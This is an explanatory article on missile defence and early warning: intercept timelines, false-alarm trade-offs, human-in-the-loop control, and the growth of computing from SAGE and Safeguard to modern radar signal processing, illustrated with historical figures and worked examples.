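# Computing power and the automation of missile defence and early warning

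## What does a missile defence have to do, and how much time does it have?

Missile defence means detecting, tracking and destroying missiles, or the warheads they carry, in flight. Early warning means detecting a missile attack and reporting it to commanders and political leaders, without intercepting anything. Both start from faint signals, such as a radar echo or the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and both have to lead to a decision before the missile lands. Since 1957 the United States has worked on defences against ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel in the first minutes and then coast to the target like a thrown stone. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates the cost of this work at more than $400 billion and finds that no system has yet proved effective against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles.

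Computers do much of this work because people alone could not do so many calculations in the time available, which depends on the missile.

### One missile, from launch to impact

A solid-fuel missile takes about 35 minutes to reach a city 10,000 km away, according to Wright (2026) in *Space-based Missile Defense*. Engineers divide the flight into three phases.

The boost phase lasts as long as the rocket burns. A solid-fuel missile of this range burns for about three minutes and stops at an altitude of about 200 km, while older liquid-fuel types burn for four or five minutes. A missile is easiest to detect in this phase because its exhaust glows brightly in the infrared, and the warhead and any decoys are still together on one large rocket, but it is hard to reach in time. The American Physical Society estimates that an interceptor based on land, at sea or on an aircraft would usually have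 to start within about 500 km of the meeting point and launch less than a minute after the first detection. In *Golden Dome*, a critique of the nationwide shield that the United States began planning in 2025, Lamb and Grego (2025) estimate that the interceptor would have about 100 to 200 seconds to get there. Interceptors in orbit could start closer, but their orbits keep carrying them out of position, so a defence would need a great many of them.

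The midcourse phase begins when the engine stops. The missile can release its warhead and anything else it carries within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout, and all of it coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Only gravity acts on these objects, which helps the defence because a computer can accurately predict where each one will be. But there is no air to slow the lighter objects, so flimsy decoys, spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation travel as fast as a heavy warhead. Davis and Couch, two engineers who had worked on the US Army's programme, added nuts, bolts and panels to the list in *Ballistic Missile Defense* in 1980. Telling the warhead from all these objects is called discrimination, and Wright considers the problem of midcourse decoys unsolved after decades of work.

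The terminal phase starts when the objects re-enter the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 km, and it lasts less than a minute. Drag and heat now make some of the decoys easier to tell from the warhead. Davis and Couch describe a defence that waits for this effect, which leaves around 30 seconds to detect, track and destroy the target. At 7 km per second, roughly the speed of an intercontinental warhead, an object covers about 200 km in that time. The American Physical Society expects the air to strip away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so. A defence that waits until the warhead is exposed therefore has only a few seconds to act, compared with most of half an hour while the warhead is hidden among other objects. Because an interceptor cannot travel far in half a minute, a terminal defence protects only a limited area, such as one city or one base.

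### Shorter flights

The missiles that defences shoot down in actual wars fly much shorter distances. Iranian ballistic missiles travel more than 1,000 km to reach Israel. The Israeli military's Home Front Command, which runs the public alarms, expects to give people about ten minutes to find shelter once it detects a launch. Sirens sound 90 seconds before impact, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF Home Front Command set to alter warning times for Iranian attacks*.

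Defenders have less time when the target is closer to the launch site. In June 2025 Iran fired at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. General Caine told reporters that the crews operating Patriot, a US system of ground-based interceptors, expected to have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail (*Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*, 2025). Kuwait City is less than 90 km from Iran. A military analyst interviewed by Harding (*One minute to impact*, 2026) thought its defenders might have as little as 45 seconds to identify a missile, work out its path and launch an interceptor.

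The home-made rockets that Israel built its Iron Dome system to stop are at the bottom of the scale. They fly 7 to 70 km at about 1 km per second, so the flight lasts a minute or two at most. Israel National News reports a gap of 15 to 90 seconds between detection and siren for launches from Lebanon.

These short-range rockets are easier to defend against in other respects. They are slow, and Iron Dome intercepts them inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless. Their warheads carry about 10 kg of explosive. Good results against them are therefore weak evidence of how well a defence would work against intercontinental missiles, which fly seven times as fast and carry nuclear weapons.

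### From signal to decision

Whatever the range, information passes through the same three levels: sensor, data processing and decision.

A sensor receives radiation and passes on detections. On a warning satellite, a grid of tiny detectors turns infrared light into electrical signals, which are used to form an image, according to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit for the US Congress. A radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. In the radar that Davis and Couch describe, several hundred beams sweep the upper sky in a pattern that no object can cross without meeting at least one of them. When an echo comes back, the radar sends further pulses to check that something is really there. Both kinds of sensor report an object only if its signal is stronger than a certain level, called the detection threshold.

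Data processing turns detections into tracks, which are computed estimates of each object's position and velocity. When the radar reports something new, the computer opens a file on it, orders more pulses towards the spot where the object should be next, and calculates its first position and velocity from the echoes. After that it may update the track 20 times a second. Once it has followed the object for a short while, it runs tests to judge whether the object is a warhead. If not, the computer keeps the file but checks on the object less often, so that it does not have to start again with the same piece of debris. It may be processing tens of thousands of radar images at once. The satellite's processing is simpler. Its processor finds possible missiles in the raw image, joins the detections into two-dimensional tracks that give position, motion across the field of view and brightness, and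 puts each track into a standard message for the ground.

The decision level receives tracks and estimates of where they will end, and passes on an order or a warning. In missile defence, this work is called battle management and consists of choosing which interceptor to fire at which target, and when. In early warning, it consists of judging whether the screens show an attack.

The levels are kinds of work, and the same work can be done in different places. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, divided the country's warning system into separate segments, with sensors at one end, command posts at the other, and computer centres and communication links in between. The satellites that the US Space Development Agency is now building are meant to do much of the work of those centres and links in orbit. In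 both arrangements, each level passes on much less information than it receives. Computers reduce an image to a few numbers and then to a symbol on a screen, so the officer at the end judges a machine-produced summary.

### A message or an intercept

An early warning need not be very exact, but it must tell its recipients that missiles are coming, roughly how many, and where they will land. The Pentagon wants it to be timely, continuous and unambiguous, according to GAO. When Iran fired some 300 missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024, alarms alerted US Space Force crews, who had to calculate the paths and likely impact areas. Such crews pass on their alerts within minutes, if not seconds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*.

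Missile defence ends in an intercept, so the track must be good enough to bring two fast objects, the interceptor and the missile, together or nearly together. Early warning and missile defence often depend on each other. At Al Udeid, an early warning operator sat next to the lieutenant responsible for the firing.

The harm a mistake does depends on the system. A false warning does no lasting harm if somebody catches it before anyone acts on it. On 12 July 2026, phones in central Israel showed an alert about incoming missiles when there were none. The cause was apparently a fault at a mobile phone company, where a repair had sent old messages out again (Ben Kimon and Fuchs, 2026, *Did You Get an Alert This Morning About Fire from Iran? It's a Fault*, ynet, in Hebrew). In a nuclear warning system, the same sort of error could reach leaders who have only minutes to decide whether to launch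 missiles that nobody can call back. If a warning never comes, people lose the time they would have had to shelter or respond.

In missile defence, a false alarm wastes an interceptor, which for the current Patriot model can cost $10 million by Harding's figure. If the supposed missile is an airliner, the interceptor can kill everyone on board. When a real missile gets through, the damage depends on its warhead, so the payload matters more than the percentage of missiles stopped. In the April 2024 attack on Israel, the American Physical Society estimates that about 60 Iranian ballistic missiles failed on their own and about 60 others flew on. The defenders stopped 60 to 80 per cent of those that flew on. About ten hit their targets, two air bases and a radar site, and did little damage. At the same interception rate, a single nuclear warhead reaching a city would have been catastrophic.

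### False alarms and missed attacks

No detection threshold eliminates both missed launches and false alarms. Lowering the threshold lets a sensor report fainter missiles, but also more of the other things in the air and on the ground that look like a rocket plume, and raising it to remove many of these false alarms makes the sensor miss some real launches. Better processing can reduce both errors by distinguishing plumes from their lookalikes more reliably, but any given equipment still has this trade-off.

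A country that fears a surprise nuclear attack will choose to miss nothing and accept false alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences at American command posts between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly seven a day, about sensor readings or sensor adjustments with no threatening launch behind them. They counted another 147 about detections that might have meant a threat to North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to the next stage, which brings in senior officers, and none had ever led to the last stage, which brings in the president. People evaluated the alarms using data that computers had prepared.

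More evidence makes the choice easier, but it takes time to collect. The American system uses sensors to detect two physically different signs of an attack, first the heat of the rocket and then a radar echo from the object itself. For an intercontinental missile, the radar echo comes several minutes after the heat is detected.

In June 2025 Israel tried warning people earlier, on weaker evidence. Besides the ten-minute alert and the siren, the Home Front Command began to warn people 18 to 30 minutes ahead, based on signs that Iranian crews were preparing their launchers. One such alert kept people near their shelters for about four hours because Iran did not fire when expected. Before another attack no early alert came, and in the confusion some people did not reach shelter in time. The evidence was too weak to justify the extra warning time, and the Jerusalem Post reported that the command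 dropped the early alert within days.

### Who takes which step

Automation is the transfer of a specific step from a person to a machine. The step has to be named because an "automated" missile defence could be almost anything. In the system that Davis and Couch describe, the computer directs the radar beams, keeps the files and sorts the objects. Either a person or the computer could still give the order to fire.

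Two arrangements are common for controlling the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves. For example, a battery's computer might track an incoming missile and propose an interceptor, but an officer has to press a button to launch it. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself unless a person stops it. In the same example, the computer would show the officer a countdown and launch the interceptor at the end if the officer did nothing.

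American policy makes much the same distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, classes them mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. By this standard, an old computer that fires when a countdown ends is more autonomous than a new one that waits for an operator to press a button. The directive also recognises weapons with the human out of the loop, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention once switched on.

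If an officer in the loop, who must approve each shot, is distracted or too slow, a real missile gets through. With an officer on the loop, the system fires unless the officer stops it, so the same lapse lets a mistaken shot go ahead.

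## Why did missile defence need computers from the start?

Before computers, people processed the data in air defence. A radar operator read an aircraft's position off a screen and telephoned it to a control centre, where others plotted it on a map, worked out the aircraft's course and directed fighters towards it by radio. In 1940 this system worked well enough for the British to inflict heavy losses on German bombing raids. Its weakness was that every report had to pass through several people. On 7 December 1941, two soldiers at a US Army radar on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, but nobody acted on the report, as Winkler (1997) recounts in *Searching the Skies*.

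Atomic bombs raised the standard that a defence had to meet. In the Second World War, shooting down 10 to 15 per cent of the attackers was acceptable, but a defence against nuclear warheads had to stop 95 to 100 per cent, according to *History of ABM Development*, part of Bell Laboratories' account of its work on anti-ballistic missiles (ABM). *The Birth of SAGE*, an official Air Defense Command history, records an estimate from around 1950 that the US defences then under construction would stop at most 30 per cent of attacking bombers, and perhaps as few as 5 per cent.

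### SAGE: tracking bombers by computer

The first bottleneck was plotting by hand. The US Air Force removed it with SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to design in 1951. By 1963 it had 24 direction centres across the country, according to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*. Each centre covered one sector and had its own AN/FSQ-7, an IBM computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. Each computer consisted of two identical machines, so that one could take over if the other failed. IBM says the computer weighed 250 tons and the whole network cost around $8 billion.

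Radars around the sector sent their detections to the centre over telephone lines as digital signals. Each radar measured positions from its own location, so the centre's AN/FSQ-7 computer first converted them all to a single map. It then joined successive detections into tracks, stored the position and velocity of each aircraft, calculated guidance orders for fighters and missiles, and updated the operators' screens every two and a half seconds. *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, gives the computer's speed as about 75,000 instructions per second. That is 0.075 million instructions per second (MIPS), the unit engineers later used to measure throughput, the amount of work a computer does per second.

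At that speed, the designers had to save time wherever they could. A position on a map has two coordinates, so they built the machine to process both with a single instruction, which roughly doubled its speed on such calculations. Finding data and moving it in and out took well over half of the time, so they let the computer keep calculating while this happened. It still had to do its jobs in turn, repeating many of them every few seconds but others only once a minute, and several minutes could pass before new data fully affected the whole system.

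More than 100 people worked in a direction centre, most of them at screens. An operator could aim a light gun, a hand-held pointer with a light sensor, at an aircraft on the screen and give it an identification number, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. According to *SAGE Talk Transcript*, the text of a presentation on the system, tracking operators watched all the traffic and passed any track they could not identify to the identification section, where operators judged whether it was hostile. A senior director then assessed the threat and assigned the track to a weapons director, who decided whether to send fighters.

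The designers left these steps to people, so SAGE automated most of the data processing but very little of the decision-making. Everett and colleagues thought that people recognised some patterns faster than any computer of the time, and that identifying an aircraft or committing a weapon took tactical judgement.

No war tested the network, so nobody can say how many bombers it would have stopped. Rozee (2015) argues in an undergraduate thesis, *The Air Force Goes Digital*, that it never worked, because enemy bombers could easily have jammed its radars. A faster computer would not have helped much against jamming, since it cannot track aircraft that the radars fail to detect. By the time the network was complete in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat. Some SAGE routines ran once a minute, and a warhead travelling at 7 km per second covers more than 400 km in that time.

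### Nike-Zeus: one radar for each target

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, began studying defence against missiles for the US Army in 1955. By December its engineers had concluded that speeds were so high and reaction times so short that every operation would have to be automatic. People would keep only a veto, an arrangement later called a "human on the loop".

Missile defence needed computers for guidance as well as for fast reaction. Air resistance slows a re-entering warhead by up to 60 g, or 60 times the acceleration of gravity, while the interceptor that Bell proposed could manoeuvre at only 10 g at an altitude of 30 km. The interceptor could not follow such a change once it had begun, so the guidance system had to predict the slowdown and steer the interceptor to where the warhead would be.

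Many scientists thought intercepting a warhead was impossible and compared it to hitting a bullet with a bullet. Bell's engineers responded by simulating about 50,000 intercepts, which largely ended the doubts about accuracy, according to *History of ABM Development*. The simulations were good evidence that an interceptor could reach a warhead that a radar was already tracking. Telling the warhead from decoys was a separate problem, which the same engineers listed as a major concern.

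The study led to Nike-Zeus. *NIKE-ZEUS System*, another chapter of the Bell history, describes a rotating radar that searched the whole sky and updated the position of each object every six seconds. Special-purpose circuits turned the echoes into tracks automatically. These tracks were too coarse for the last part of an intercept, so each target also needed a Target Track Radar, a dish nearly 7 metres wide on a mount that weighed about 68 tonnes. Hydraulic motors kept the dish pointed at one object. A smaller dish followed the interceptor. From the two positions, the Target Intercept Computer predicted where the paths would meet, steered the interceptor and gave the command to explode. The computer could add two numbers in 2.5 microseconds, or up to 400,000 additions per second.

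The smallest planned battery had three target radars and two of these computers. *NIKE-ZEUS System* lists one computer's capacity as three engagements at a time in one passage and six in another. Even at the lower figure, the two computers could steer interceptors in six engagements, while the radars could precisely follow only three targets. The number of radars was now the limit, and the battery could follow more targets at once only if the Army bought more radars.

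### The Soviet intercept of 4 March 1961

The Soviet Union tested a similar arrangement first. Engineers under Grigorii Kisunko had built an experimental defence called System A at Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan. On 4 March 1961, its V-1000 interceptor destroyed the warhead of an R-12 missile launched from Kapustin Yar. Gruntman (2018), in *The Man Who Shot Down a Long-Range Ballistic Missile*, calls this the first intercept and destruction of a long-range missile's warhead. The US Army had already intercepted several shorter-range missiles, according to the bookseller Lavoisier's description of the book.

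Ground radars supplied the tracking data, and commands from the ground steered the V-1000 interceptor and set off its warhead, according to Air Power Australia. The M-40 computer controlled the radars and guided the interceptor, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. It used vacuum tubes and some transistors, could perform up to 40,000 operations per second, and held 4,096 words in its main memory.

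The Soviet M-40 was probably no faster than the American AN/FSQ-7, although an operation on the first is not quite equivalent to an instruction on the second. The M-40 was fast enough to guide one interceptor to one warhead. Missile defence needed much more computing power later, when it had to deal with many objects at once.

The American tests against intercontinental missiles began in June 1962 at Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll about 7,000 km from the launch site in California. In the first test, the target's empty fuel tank broke up near the warhead. The tracking equipment had a special mode that was supposed to detect when the radar had begun to follow debris, but it did not show that the radar had lost the warhead. On 19 July a Zeus interceptor passed within 2 km of an Atlas missile. One news agency called it a "majestic bullseye", but it was officially recorded as a partial success, according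 to the U.S. Army's *A Majestic Bullseye*. The first full success followed on 12 December.

Passing within 2 km could count as a near success because Zeus was to carry a nuclear warhead, which would destroy its target from a distance. The V-1000, whose warhead scattered fragments, had to come much closer. By November 1963 the Americans had rated nine of 13 tests successful, three partly successful and one a failure. Each test was against a single missile, so none showed how Zeus would have coped with a large attack.

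The government had already decided in January 1963 not to deploy it. Planners expected that by the early 1970s the Soviet Union could send many warheads at once, along with decoys and chaff, a cloud of thin metal strips that reflect radar waves. The cost of defending the whole country and the fear of upsetting the nuclear balance also counted against deployment. The Army continued research under the name Nike-X.

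### Phased arrays move the limit to the processor

A phased-array radar points its beam electronically, by shifting the timing of many small elements, so no heavy dish has to turn. Bell Laboratories began studying such radars for missile defence in 1960 and built a prototype, the Multifunction Array Radar, in New Mexico. In September 1964 the prototype tracked its first real target, a balloon, for 50 minutes. One such radar would replace three of the four radar types in Nike-Zeus, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*.

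Zeus needed an extra dish for each extra target. The beam of a phased array can change direction within microseconds, so one antenna can follow many targets by pointing at each in turn. But a computer has to aim the beam each time, process the echo and calculate where to aim next. The number of targets the radar could follow therefore depended on both its power and how many of these cycles the computer could complete each second.

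*NIKE-X System*, the Bell history's chapter on the programme, states that the best large computers of the time could not handle the load of the attacks that planners now expected. The designers moved the first, repetitive round of calculations on the radar echoes from the main computer to separate, hard-wired processors, but they still needed a much faster general-purpose machine for everything else.

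### Safeguard: many processors, one memory

That machine was the Central Logic and Control computer, or CLC. Bell Laboratories began developing it in 1963, with the computer maker Univac as a major subcontractor, and had a prototype running in 1967. It went into Safeguard, the system the United States built in North Dakota to protect its Minuteman missile silos.

*SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, 1975) attributes the demand for computing to the radar, which needed new commands at least every few milliseconds. The computer had to finish its calculations between one radar event and the next, and the paper puts the peak load at about 10 MIPS. When Bell designed the CLC, 1.5 MIPS was close to the limit for a single processor, so the engineers combined up to ten processors.

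*SAFEGUARD System*, another chapter of the Bell history, lists seven processors for the battle software at the site that controlled the interceptors. At 1.5 MIPS each, they gave 10.5 MIPS, just over the estimated peak. The site's other three processors, which would have raised the total to 15 MIPS, ran simulated attacks for training and testing, and served as spares.

All the processors could read the same memory units, some of which held instructions and others data such as target positions. The engineers divided the work into short tasks, most of them under 500 instructions long, and the operating system kept a list of them in order of priority. When a processor became free, it received the next task that was ready. Several processors could run the same tracking routine for different targets at once, all reading one copy of its instructions.

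Sharing one copy of the instructions saved scarce memory, but when several processors needed the same instruction at once, all but one had to wait. The designers reduced the waiting by splitting each instruction memory in half and storing successive instructions in alternate halves. They also stored extra copies of the instructions for the most urgent tasks. The remaining delays made it harder to gain speed by adding processors. Davis and Couch report that in simulations with 15 processors, the gain in performance fell 10 per cent short of what the engineers had expected.

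The hardware proved very reliable. By 1980 the CLC at the early warning radar in North Dakota had been running day and night for nearly ten years without a significant failure. The software was less satisfactory, because dividing it into so many small tasks had made it complex, and changes to one part often broke another.

### Faster and smaller machines in the 1970s and 1980s

In the 1970s the Army worked on Site Defense, which would intercept warheads in the terminal phase. Its radar had to find the warheads among decoys, fragments of fuel tanks and other clutter, which added to the computing load. Since each system would cover only a small area, the country would need many of them. To keep the cost down, the designers chose a commercial computer, the CDC 7700 from Control Data Corporation.

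The CDC 7700 had two central processors, each with nine units that could work on different instructions at the same time. Most of these units could accept a new instruction before finishing earlier ones. Each processor's clock ticked every 27.5 nanoseconds, or about 36 million times per second. If both processors had started one instruction at every tick, they would have reached 73 million instructions per second (MIPS). On real missile-defence programs, the machine ran at just over 19 MIPS, about a quarter of that rate.

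Part of the difference came from the kind of program it had to run. A processor that works like an assembly line is efficient when the next instruction is known in advance. Missile-defence software often has to choose between two courses depending on a result, such as whether an object is still a threat, and the line cannot fill with the right instructions until that result is ready. Interruptions from outside caused similar delays. The CDC 7700 was still nearly twice as fast as Safeguard's computer at its peak.

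Even 19 MIPS left little room for growth. Davis and Couch calculated that updating 300 tracks 20 times per second would alone take 18 MIPS. For the 1980s, designers also wanted sensors above the atmosphere that could process their own data. Each would need a computer of 50 to 100 MIPS that fit in less than two cubic feet (about 57 litres), whereas the AN/FSQ-7 had occupied an acre of floor.

### How much faster is a processor of 2025?

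A 2025 desktop processor may have 16 cores, each running at about 4 billion cycles per second. If every core finishes two instructions per cycle, the processor reaches 128,000 MIPS. That is almost 13,000 times the peak load of Safeguard and about 1.7 million times the speed of the AN/FSQ-7.

| Machine | Date | Approximate throughput |
|---|---|---|
| AN/FSQ-7 (SAGE) | prototype 1956 | 0.075 MIPS |
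| M-40 (System A) | intercept in 1961 | up to 0.04 million operations per second |
| CLC (Safeguard) | prototype 1967 | 10 MIPS at peak |
| CDC 7700 (Site Defense) | 1970s | over 19 MIPS |
| Computer aboard a sensor | goal for the 1980s | 50 to 100 MIPS |
| 16-core desktop processor | 2025 | 128,000 MIPS, assuming two instructions per cycle |

The comparison is rough because instructions differ in how much work they do. One instruction on the AN/FSQ-7 could handle two short numbers, while one on a modern processor can multiply eight or more pairs of much longer numbers. Manufacturers therefore now usually rate chips for heavy numerical work by arithmetic operations per second. The figures also describe different things. The 10 MIPS for Safeguard was an estimate of the peak load, the 19 MIPS for the CDC 7700 was measured, and the modern figure depends on an assumption about how many instructions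 the processor completes per cycle. Some programs complete more than two, and others spend most of their time waiting for memory and complete far fewer than one.

MIPS also doesn't measure whether each answer arrives in time. A high average speed doesn't help a radar that needs a command within a few milliseconds if the command comes late. But a factor of 13,000 is too large for these reservations to change the main result. The tracking calculation that would have used nearly all of the CDC 7700's capacity would use a tiny fraction of a desktop processor's.

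Three limits had therefore disappeared or become much less important. People no longer had to plot each aircraft, each target no longer needed its own dish, and the basic arithmetic of following a few hundred objects no longer required a special computer. Davis and Couch had expected something like this in 1980, when they wrote that raw throughput was perhaps the easiest requirement to meet. They thought it would be harder to build systems that could handle unexpected conditions and keep working when parts failed.

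Other limits had little to do with processors. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere weaken radar signals, and the planners of Nike-X expected fireballs to block the view of their main radar. If a decoy returns the same echo as a warhead, a faster computer is no better at telling them apart. The interceptor also needs time to fly, however quickly the computer works out where to send it. Sprint, the short-range interceptor of Nike-X and Safeguard, typically took about ten seconds to reach a target 12 km up and 18 km away. Zeus needed about five minutes to intercept a target some 550 km away.

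## How does a computer run a radar?

The beam of a phased-array radar moves only when a computer sends the antenna new settings. In Safeguard, the computer also set the frequency of each transmission, the times at which the receiver was open and the detection threshold, according to *SAFEGUARD System*.

A current example is the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), which the US Army is buying for its Patriot batteries. Its three fixed faces cover all directions at once, according to *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E. Any radar of this kind has to point its beams, filter the echoes, pick out detections and divide its time among many objects.

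### Pointing the beam

The face of a phased array holds many small antenna elements. If they all transmit the same wave in step, the waves reinforce one another straight ahead. To send the beam off at an angle θ, the computer has to make up for the extra distance, d sin θ, that the wave from one element travels compared with the wave from its neighbour. It does so by shifting the phase, the point that each wave has reached in its cycle. The shift between neighbouring elements is

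Δφ = 2πd sin θ / λ

where d is the distance between them and λ is the wavelength. A full cycle is 2π, or 360 degrees.

Suppose the elements are half a wavelength apart and the beam should point 30 degrees to one side. The sine of 30 degrees is ½, so the phase shift between neighbouring elements is 2π × ½ × ½ = π/2, or 90 degrees. Successive elements therefore get phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the fifth is back at 0.

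If the elements were a full wavelength apart, the same beam would need a shift of 180 degrees. A beam 30 degrees to the other side needs the same shift, so the radar would send out both beams, and an echo could come from either one.

Safeguard's main computer sent only the beam's direction to a smaller, separate beam-steering computer, which calculated a phase for every element and corrected for manufacturing errors and the frequency in use, according to Johnson's *Ballistic-Missile Defense Radars* (1970). The Missile Site Radar had 5,001 elements on each of its four faces. On the larger Perimeter Acquisition Radar, which searched for missiles at long range, the phase shifters took four-bit commands. Four bits allow 16 settings, 22.5 degrees apart, so a shift of 90 degrees was exact but most others had to be rounded.

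### From echo to distance and speed

A radar needs long pulses to put enough energy on a distant object, but short ones to measure distance precisely. Engineers solve this by steadily changing the frequency during a long pulse (a "chirp") and then compressing the echo with a matched filter.

At every possible delay, the filter multiplies the received signal by a copy of the transmitted pulse, sample by sample, and adds up the products. Where the copy lines up with an echo, the products reinforce one another and the sum peaks sharply, while elsewhere they mostly cancel. If the only disturbance is steady random noise, no other linear filter makes the echo stand out better.

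*Radar Signal Processing* (Purdy, Blankenship and colleagues, 2000) describes ALCOR, a radar on Kwajalein that observed re-entering warheads. Its pulse lasted 10 microseconds, so without compression the radar could not have separated points less than 1.5 km apart. But the frequency swept across 512 MHz during the pulse, so after compression the radar could separate points about 30 cm apart.

ALCOR's first compressor for a wide stretch of range was an analogue circuit that filled seven racks. Crystals about an inch long replaced it in 1974, but each crystal worked with only one kind of pulse, and the Army wanted a radar that could use many. The Digital Convolver System, finished in 1979, could switch between pulses because it stored the echo as numbers. It had until the next measurement to process them. The system contained about 27,500 integrated circuits and drew 15 kW.

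Much of the gain came from a better algorithm. Comparing 16,384 samples with an equally long copy at every delay takes about 268 million multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies, reduces that to a few hundred thousand. The 1979 machine completed one transform every 136 microseconds.

Doppler processing measures speed. The echo from an object approaching at speed v returns at a slightly higher frequency, by 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 5 cm, an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second raises the frequency by 10,000 hertz, while a hillside doesn't change it. The processor compares the echoes of several successive pulses and sorts them by frequency, which separates the aircraft from the hill behind it. In the 1970s Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built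 such a processor for airport radars. It sorted the echoes from each sweep of the antenna into more than three million cells, each a combination of distance, direction and speed.

The choice of pulse can also reduce the computing a radar needs. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar would have needed a bank of search filters for pulses of constant frequency, each filter matched to a different Doppler shift. It needed only one for a chirp, according to *Perimeter Acquisition Radar*, a chapter of the Bell Laboratories history. A Doppler shift mainly makes a chirp's echo appear at a slightly different distance, so the filter still detects it.

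### Many beams from one set of samples

In a conventional phased array, electronic circuits shift the signals from the elements and add them together before a computer receives anything. The sum covers one direction, and information about other directions is lost. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar could receive several beams at once, but only because it had a separate receiver channel for each.

Digital beamforming turns the signal from each element, or each small group of elements, into numbers before adding the signals together. The computer can then apply one set of phase shifts to form a beam in one direction, and apply a different set to the same samples to form another beam.

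Each beam requires its own weighted sum at every sampling instant. Purdy and colleagues calculate the operations needed per second as four times the number of elements times the sampling rate. For 1,000 elements sampled 10 million times a second, that is 40 billion operations per second for one beam and 4 trillion for a hundred beams. The 2025 desktop processor from the previous section completes about 128 billion instructions per second. One instruction can do several multiplications, so the real gap is smaller, but it explains why designers use specialised chips and often digitise groups of elements instead of single ones.

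Receiving many beams at once lets a radar search a wide area faster. To use a hundred receiving beams, however, the radar has to spread the same pulse energy over all those directions, so each object returns a weaker echo.

The same samples also allow the computer to suppress jamming (deliberate interference). It adjusts the weights until the array picks up almost nothing from the jammer's direction. Under simple conditions, cancelling N jammers takes N + 1 weights. The computation needed to find the weights grows with the cube of their number, so doubling them takes eight times as much computation. For a proposed radar in orbit, the computer would have had to recalculate the weights about 200 times a second, because the jammers' directions would keep changing as the satellite moved.

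In 1985 engineers at Lincoln Laboratory thought a satellite could carry enough computing power to calculate 25 weights. They then designed MUSE, a single wafer of silicon that calculated 64 weights several hundred times a second on about 10 watts. MUSE was so fast because it could do only one kind of calculation. Purdy and colleagues equate its speed to about 3 billion instructions per second, while designers in 1980 had hoped for 50 to 100 million aboard a sensor.

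### Setting the threshold

After filtering, the computer has a signal strength for every cell and has to report the ones that probably contain an object. Noise alone sometimes produces a strong signal. For simple receiver noise, the probability that an empty cell exceeds the detection threshold is

P = exp(−T)

where T is the threshold in units of the mean noise power.

Suppose a radar tests a million cells a second, and each empty cell has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold. The radar then produces one false alarm a second on average. This requires a threshold of T = ln(1,000,000) = 13.8. Raising T to 18.4 lowers the probability to one in 100 million and reduces false alarms to one every 100 seconds.

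Raising the threshold by only a third removes 99 per cent of the false alarms, but an echo must then be a third stronger to be detected. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so the radar detects the same object at a distance about 7 per cent shorter. A radar that could detect a warhead 3,000 km away loses about 200 km of range, or roughly 30 seconds of warning if the warhead travels at 7 km per second.

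Finer processing makes the problem slightly worse. If a better computer divides the same sky into ten times as many cells, noise has ten times as many chances to cause a false alarm, and T has to rise from 13.8 to 16.1 to keep the rate at one a second.

Repeated looks allow a much lower threshold. At T = 6.9, half the original value, an empty cell gives a false alarm once in a thousand looks. If the computer requires three detections in four looks, noise that is independent from one look to the next passes only about four times in a billion. However, a real object must also exceed the threshold three times, and the extra looks take time. The radars that supplied SAGE already used a similar method. For each distance, a circuit added one to a count when an echo exceeded a first threshold and subtracted one when it did not. The radar reported an aircraft when the count passed a second threshold.

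Echoes from rain, hills and birds don't behave like simple noise, so a fixed threshold that works in clear air can fill the screen with false alarms in a storm. The airport processor kept adjusting its thresholds to avoid this. It set the threshold for moving objects from the average signal within half a nautical mile of each cell, and the threshold for stationary objects from a stored map of ground echoes. It also raised thresholds in areas where flocks of birds caused too many reports. In a few small spots with persistent false alarms it suppressed all detections, so the radar could not detect aircraft there either. In a competition with an improved version of the SAGE-type detector, the processor produced markedly fewer false alarms and was markedly better at detecting real targets.

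### Dividing the radar's time

A pulse takes 20 milliseconds to reach an object 3,000 km away and return, and no computer can shorten that time. Keeping the beam on an object for twice as long doubles the strength of the signal relative to the noise, but an object twice as far away returns a signal 16 times weaker. The software must therefore divide the radar's limited time and energy among searching for new objects, confirming possible detections and tracking known objects.

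A computer runs a radar by sending it a stream of commands. According to a patent text on USPTO.report, one command specifies which antenna face to use, the beam's direction, the number of pulses, their frequency and how quickly they follow one another.

Another passage in the patent records on USPTO.report gives a rule for choosing the next command. The priority of searching is the time since the last search command divided by the intended interval, so a value above 1 means the search is overdue. If the radar should search every 10 milliseconds and last did so 12 milliseconds ago, the priority is 1.2. A track with a priority of 1.5 would go before that search, and one with 1.1 would go after it. A separate type of command confirms possible detections, so the radar can check one immediately instead of waiting for the next sweep.

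The schedule also determines how much computing the radar needs. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar measured each target only about 100 times over several minutes. One processor needed 1 or 2 milliseconds to turn each measurement into a new prediction of the target's path, so Johnson estimated that it could follow more than 1,000 objects. The terminal defence that Davis and Couch described needed far more computing per object, because it updated its tracks 20 times a second. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar also automatically tested its own equipment every 50 milliseconds, between its other tasks.

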